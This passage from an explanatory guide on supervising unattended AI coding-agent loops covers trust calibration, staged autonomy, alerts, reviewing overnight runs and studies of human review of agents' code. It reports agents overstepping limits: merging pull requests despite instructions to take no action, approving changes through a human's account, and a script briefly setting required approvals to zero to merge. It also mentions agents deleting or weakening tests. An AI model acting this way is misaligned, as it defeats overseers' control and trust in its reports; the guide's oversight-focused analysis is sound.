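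No realistic number of clean runs can show that the risk of a rare disaster is acceptably low. After 300 clean runs, the chance of a $50,000 loss could still be 1% per run, an expected loss of $500 each time. Counting runs can help an operator decide whether the agent's code is usually good enough, but the operator still needs safeguards that keep the agent away from the production database.

### When earlier results no longer apply

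The calculation assumes that future runs resemble past ones. Changing any part of the setup weakens that assumption:

- **The model.** A new model may be better on average but make different mistakes. If it writes code that looks more convincing, the operator's usual way of reviewing may catch fewer of them.
- **The harness.** In Qu and colleagues' tests, the same model overstepped far more often in one harness than in another. The tool can also change without the operator doing anything, and Anthropic says Claude Code improves daily.
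- **The prompt.** A new line can fix one fault and introduce another. Iterations that ran before the last edit to the prompt are therefore weaker evidence than those that followed it.
- **The repository.** The agent changes it with every commit. Twenty clean iterations in a small, tidy project may say little about the next 20, when the agent has to build on its own code.
- **The task.** Fifty successful additions to a test suite show that the agent can write tests in that project. They don't show that it can change how users log in.

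An operator doesn't have to discard the whole record after every change. Fixing a typo in the prompt is unlikely to matter, but switching models could affect everything. The operator can keep a few completed tasks, rerun them on a copy of the old code after each substantial change, and compare the results. This can reveal an obvious decline, but a few tasks can't show that a rare failure has become more common.

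Iterations in one loop are also not independent. They share a prompt, and each starts from files that earlier ones changed, so a single misunderstanding can spoil many of them. Twenty iterations from one run are usually weaker evidence than twenty spread over several days and kinds of task.

### Matching trust to reliability

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people rely on automated systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it where it fails, and people who trust it too little do by hand what it could have done well. Designers should therefore aim for well-calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible.

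Lee and See add two requirements. Trust should change noticeably when the system's capability does, which they call resolution. It should also apply to particular functions and circumstances instead of to the system as a whole, which they call specificity. For example, trusting a particular loop to write tests, but not to edit the test settings, is much more specific than trusting Claude Code in general.

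With most coding agents, the user's permission settings and instructions stay the same until the user edits them, even if the user's trust in the agent changes. Hedwig, a coding agent that Shukla and colleagues presented in May 2026, instead changes how often it checks in as it learns from the developer's decisions.

The study began with a survey of 21 engineers, all but one of whom used coding agents at least weekly. The engineers worried about subtle bugs and losing their understanding of the code. Ten were also concerned about security flaws, and nine about the agent working from outdated or incorrect information. The same engineer could want close supervision of some files and little of others.

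Hedwig runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but software outside the model decides whether each action may go ahead. It first applies any fixed rules, such as never writing to the production settings. It then calculates a score between 0 and 1 from 13 features of the action, including the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect and how often the developer has denied similar actions. In Shukla and colleagues' demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 go ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead but are marked for later inspection, and those below 0.20 make the agent stop and ask.

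Each decision by the developer adjusts the weights behind the score. Three denials on a file that defines a public interface make Hedwig more cautious there, while five approvals on a utility file make it ask less often. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area without resetting the rest. This gives Hedwig much of the specificity that Lee and See describe.

The evidence that Hedwig works is slight. Shukla and colleagues tested it with synthetic decisions from two imaginary developers, one cautious and one permissive, on two small tasks with 11 write operations in total. For the cautious developer, a language model judged that four operations needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code with written instructions asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. Each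 test ran once, and no real developers took part. According to the paper's description of the weights, training on the cautious developer's decisions also made risky kinds of change more likely to go ahead, which is the opposite of what a cautious developer would want.

A more basic problem is that Hedwig learns from approvals, and people approve bad actions. A developer who approves at least 90% of actions gets fewer check-ins, but Claude Code users overall already approve more than 90% of permission prompts. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them could teach the agent to stop asking. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes and whether the tests pass, which should help, but Shukla and colleagues didn't test it with a careless developer. Changes that someone later had to reverse would be a better guide to reliability than approvals alone.

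### A four-stage sequence

The sequence below combines Pocock's progression, Osmani's rule and the arithmetic above. It is untested, and its numbers are starting points. A failure means a bad change that passed the loop's checks, an action outside the agent's limits, or a correction that those checks wouldn't have prompted. An attempt that the checks reject doesn't count as a failure, because it uses only time and tokens.

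| Stage | Advance when | Fall back when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One iteration at a time, with the operator watching | Ten iterations since the last substantial change have no failures, and the prompt answers every question the agent asked | The same fault returns after two attempts to fix the prompt: split the task or do it by hand |
| 2. Up to five iterations, with the operator nearby and the output visible | Four runs finish without a failure | The operator has to interrupt, or the agent edits files unrelated to the task: return to stage 1 |
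| 3. Up to 15 iterations in a sandbox, with the operator away | Four runs finish without a failure, and the operator has reviewed every commit | The review finds a failure that the checks missed: improve the checks and return to stage 2 |
| 4. Up to 30 iterations overnight in the same sandbox | Twenty nights pass without a failure, and each review ends before the next run: consider a higher cap or a second loop, but not both | A review is unfinished when the next run is due, or finds a failure: return to stage 3 |

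If the agent acts outside its limits at any later stage, the operator should move the loop back to stage 1, because the limits themselves need attention. If the loop gets a new model or a different kind of task, the operator should move it back to stage 2 or earlier.

The second stage lets the operator see how iterations affect one another while there is still time to act. Osmani (2026), in *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, recommends watching the live log for recurring errors. He also suggests having the script stop the loop if a change is much larger than expected or touches critical files outside the task. The operator can test such a rule at this stage and keep it for the later ones, when nobody will be reading the log.

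If every run in the first three stages uses its full cap, the operator will have seen 90 clean iterations before the first overnight run. That record is still consistent with a failure rate of 3.3% per iteration, and at that rate 63% of 30-iteration nights would include at least one failure. The record alone therefore can't justify leaving the agent unattended overnight. The operator also needs to know that the worst likely result is a branch they can delete in the morning. If a failure could email customers or alter live data, the agent shouldn't have that access overnight, however many clean runs it has completed.

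Many jobs will never reach the fourth stage. A 12-item plan may be finished during the second, with the operator watching or staying near every iteration. The full sequence is worth the effort mainly for recurring or bulk work, such as fixing hundreds of linter errors, where watching the first few dozen iterations saves time on the rest.

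## When should the operator step back in, and how?

Every unattended run ends with a person taking the work back. The operator can make that easier by deciding, before leaving, which events should bring them back early and how they will hear about each.

### Events that should bring a person back

| Event | What the loop should do | When the operator has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The run is blocked or stalled | Stop and save the agent's account of the problem | When convenient, since a stopped loop does no more harm |
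| The next action is irreversible | Pause before it | Before the action, however long that takes |
| The agent changes something outside the agreed scope | Stop and leave the files as they are for inspection | At once if the change reached a live system, otherwise before the next run |
| The budget runs out | Stop and record the run as exhausted | Before paying for more iterations |
| The result is surprising | Stop and leave the branch unmerged | Before anyone uses the result |

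A script can detect a surprising result only if the operator has specified what to expect. Before leaving, the operator can write down roughly how many files the run should change and what it should cost, and have the script stop if the actual figures are far off. A similar limit on new resources could have stopped Grigorev's oversized Terraform build before he noticed it. If a result is suspiciously good, such as test coverage jumping from 20% to 100% in one iteration, the operator should find out how it happened before merging anything.

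### How the operator finds out

A message sent when the run ends, like the one Pocock gets on WhatsApp, is enough if the loop stops by itself. But if a command hangs or the laptop loses power, no message arrives, and the operator may assume the agent is still working.

An alert during the run helps only if someone can act on it in time. Nobody could have answered an alert about the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, so the agent needs to pause before an irreversible action. Alerts suit slower problems, such as unusual spending, but they cause notification fatigue, which Lulla and colleagues list among the failures that practitioners report. If a rule wrongly flags 2% of iterations and a loop runs 50 iterations a night, the operator gets an average of one false alarm a night. If a real emergency happens once a month, the operator gets about 30 false alarms for each real one.

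The agent can also ask a question, which works well when the operator is nearby. alexop.dev describes Boris Cherny running more than 15 Claude sessions at once, with a terminal notification when one needs input. But a loop that asks a question at 1 a.m. and waits until 8 a.m. loses seven hours. Overnight, it is better for the agent to write the question in the progress file, mark the task as blocked and move on to a task that doesn't depend on the answer.

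A scheduled checkpoint brings the operator back whether or not anything has gone wrong, so the operator can catch problems that no rule anticipated. Dhruv and colleagues' workflow uses a strict version, in which work can't move to the next stage until a human approves it. But checkpoints interrupt good runs as often as bad ones.

For an overnight run, a sensible setup is for the agent to pause before doing anything irreversible, and for the operator to check on it once at a fixed time, such as before bed, and get a message when the run ends. The operator can limit wake-up alerts to signs that the agent has escaped its sandbox.

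### Reviewing an overnight run

If the script records the commit where the run started, a single git command can list every file that has changed since. The operator can then review the run in this order:

1. Find out why the run stopped. If it was stalled or exhausted, the last change may be half finished.
2. List what changed outside the agreed scope. This includes new dependencies, altered settings and anything git doesn't track, such as a database.
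3. Check whether the agent altered the tests. Look for deleted tests, skipped tests and weaker conditions, then run the original tests on the new code.
4. Read the riskiest commits, such as those that affect logins, payments or stored data, and early ones that later work builds on.
5. Read the rest for as long as time allows, and leave anything unreviewed on the branch.

An agent's early steps affect how much the operator can learn from later ones. If the agent deleted a failing test in its fifth commit, the passing test results for the next 15 commits are weaker evidence that the code works than they seem.

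The agent's summary can't replace the second step. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a startup where an agent merged two pull requests despite instructions to do research and take no action. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report.

A reported test pass can also be wrong. At the same startup, a script recorded four merges as passing because it read a summary status instead of the required test's result. Three had failed the test, and the test hadn't started for the fourth. In another case, the automated checks had passed by luck, and an engineer found that one test failed in three of five local runs. Running important tests several times can expose unreliable ones.

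Manji asked the startup's two engineers when their reviews had made a difference, and both said it was when they had tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real financial data or extreme values. One felt that reading the diff alone, "like a model would", added little. Two people are too few to settle the matter, but Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest the same thing.

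### Undoing part of a run and resuming

Suppose a run made ten commits. The fourth mistakenly changed how the program stores dates, and the seventh built on that change. The operator can undo both with `git revert`, which adds a new commit that reverses an old one and leaves the history intact. Reversing the seventh first is easiest because it depends on the fourth. If most of the run is bad, it is simpler to start a new branch from the last good commit and copy over the few changes worth keeping.

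Reverting a commit doesn't undo everything the agent did. If the agent also converted the dates in a test database, the operator has to convert them back or restore the database from a copy. The operator should then run all the tests, because the remaining code has never run without the reverted commits.

The task list has to match the code again before another agent reads it. For work that is finished but wrong, Pocock sets `passes` back to false and adds notes. The progress file is also in the repository, so reverting a commit may remove some of its entries or cause a conflict. The operator should check both files by hand and write down why they rejected the date change. Otherwise, a new agent could easily make the same change.

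The operator should supervise the next iteration because they have changed both the code and the instructions. The iteration can start from the corrected progress file. Abdo and Brom report that interrupted work in their projects resumed from task checkboxes and logs. Dhruv and colleagues keep such records in shared files, so a teammate can also take over. Pocock deletes the progress file when a sprint (a short, planned period of work) ends, so any decision that still matters should first go into permanent documentation.

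### Why coming back is hard

A new agent can learn from the files where to continue, but the operator also has to understand what happened. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem for industrial control in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). People must still take over when something goes wrong, but automation removes the everyday involvement that would keep them ready.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured part of this effect in 35 students, academics and developers. Each person wrote one small Java program by hand, produced another with a chatbot and only read the task description for a third. They then looked for errors that the researchers had planted in all three:

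| | Own code | Code made with a chatbot | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average search time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked errors that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Code from an overnight run is probably closest to the unseen code, since the operator knows the task but didn't see the agent write the program. The chatbot still saved time overall, because participants finished programming about ten minutes sooner with it and spent only 30 seconds longer looking for errors. But each program was a single method, and participants looked for errors soon after finishing it. One stopped checking once the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self". Several expected the gap to grow with larger programs.

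Comprehension debt is the gap between what people understand about their code and what they need to understand to maintain and change it. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) takes this definition from Ahmad's study of 621 diaries by 207 students. Ahmad's *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes students who accepted code without understanding it and had no trouble until they needed to change it. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* notes that heavy use of AI doesn't have to create much of this debt, but a single critical component that nobody understands can create a lot.

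Some teams give the problem back to the agent. A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that when people can't understand the code behind a bug, they have the AI fix it and then run regression tests, which check that existing features still work. This can keep a project going, but it fails when the agent is stuck, which is one of the main reasons an operator has to step back in.

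### How much review agents' code gets

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined how often people review agents' work, using 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61% and no recorded human review for 84%, though someone may have read the code without leaving a comment. But in repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. In those repositories, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on human work.

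Human review seems to have become more common since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human work. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

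Reviewers may become less careful as they do more reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months. Agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust, but the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

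The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 in their later ones. Yu and colleagues think this was mostly time in a queue, not time spent reading. Other measures also suggest a heavier load on reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments.

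Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites figures from GitClear, a company that analyzes code changes. Daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but only about 12% more than they had a year earlier. Osmani treats this as four times the code to review for a tenth more value. But the two figures have different baselines, and daily users may have written more code than non-users to begin with.

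### Defects after the merge

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code in 182 repositories for a year. Developers and agents changed agents' code about as often as human code, but they made corrective changes, such as bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate in agents' code. For each additional ten percentage points of a project's merges made without review, agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to human code.

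That finding depends on how researchers classify changes as corrective. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reran several published methods on 854,139 lines from 215 repositories. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant overall difference between agents' and human code within repositories, but the result for corrective changes varied with the classification method.

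Rahman and colleagues also compared agents that developers supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, with Devin, which they class as fully autonomous. Code from the supervised agents tended to survive unchanged for longer than human code. For Devin, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories suggested that people changed its code sooner, but only three still did after the researchers accounted for lines in the same repository often changing together. Even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that supervision was the cause, because Devin is also a different product. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found differences between autonomous agents too. Within 90 days, developers reverted Codex's pull requests at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate.

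A merge is therefore weak evidence of quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Its automated analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents found new problems, some of them severe.

### When an agent gives the approval

A recorded approval can also leave unclear whether a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* describes Bashi AI, a startup that makes software for analyzing loans. Agents had a part in at least 657 of the 786 pull requests the company merged between July and October 2026. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a business protects its customers' data. It planned to show auditors that someone other than the author had approved every change.

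From 3 October, GitHub enforced this rule on the main branch. Over the next two weeks, all 263 merges, excluding routine updates by a bot, had the required approval and a passing test. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the commits showed that an agent had also worked on the change. GitHub recorded all 71 approvals as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

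Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which were which. Engineers approved the other 192 merges, but one engineer said that review agents read the code and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked their findings and decided what to post.

The agents had enough access to change the approval rule itself. Before October, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. GitHub also counts a conditional approval as a full one, so when an engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fixed a misleading figure, both were merged without the fix.

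Manji studied a single three-person team and had directed most of its agents. But any operator who lets a loop use their own GitHub login creates the same problem. Manji recommends giving agents separate accounts, counting only approvals from a list of humans, and letting only humans change the protection settings. The team had not yet tried these measures when Manji wrote.

### Limiting unreviewed work or reading less of it

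One remedy is to stop agents from getting too far ahead of their reviewers. If a loop makes 20 commits a night and the operator can review only six of them, the backlog will reach 70 after five nights. Commenters quoted by Lulla and colleagues say that tired reviewers then become a "rubber stamp" while the automated checks still report success. alexop.dev advises running only as many agents as the team can review. A script can enforce this by holding back new work while too much awaits review, as Dhruv and colleagues' workflow does.

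Xia and Miller's results are the best evidence for such a limit, but they show only a correlation, and projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways. A limit also won't help if reviewers stop reading carefully, so Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals.

Others would reduce how much people have to read. Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that agents can now meet every goal of code review faster than people can, and that human review should focus on high-stakes changes. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI fully approves 19.2% of the company's pull requests. The system does not approve large ones, and the engineer who ships a change remains responsible for it. According to Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks*, the company started with changes that affected only tests, then had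 Codex and Claude Code review each pull request separately before a third agent applied the company's approval rules.

The companies' figures show that this saves time. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Customer.io says AI approves over 60% of its pull requests, and that these merge in a median of 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours before. The comparison probably overstates the time saved, because the AI approves the simpler changes and leaves the others to people. Merge times also don't show whether the approvals were right. The practitioners whose posts Agarwal and colleagues analyzed disagree about whether automated review improves quality. One says a tool catches about 82% of planted bugs, while another complains that automated reviewers notice style problems but miss errors that appear only under heavy load.

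Better checks also don't help anyone understand the code. Agarwal and colleagues propose that people who review only the intent of a change build up comprehension debt, however carefully they review it. This debt matters little for a hundred linter fixes, which the operator can revert without knowing them well, but much more for a payment system that somebody may have to repair at short notice. An operator could therefore let automated checks approve small, reversible changes, read a random sample of those changes, and limit how much unreviewed code the loop can add to the parts people will need to understand.
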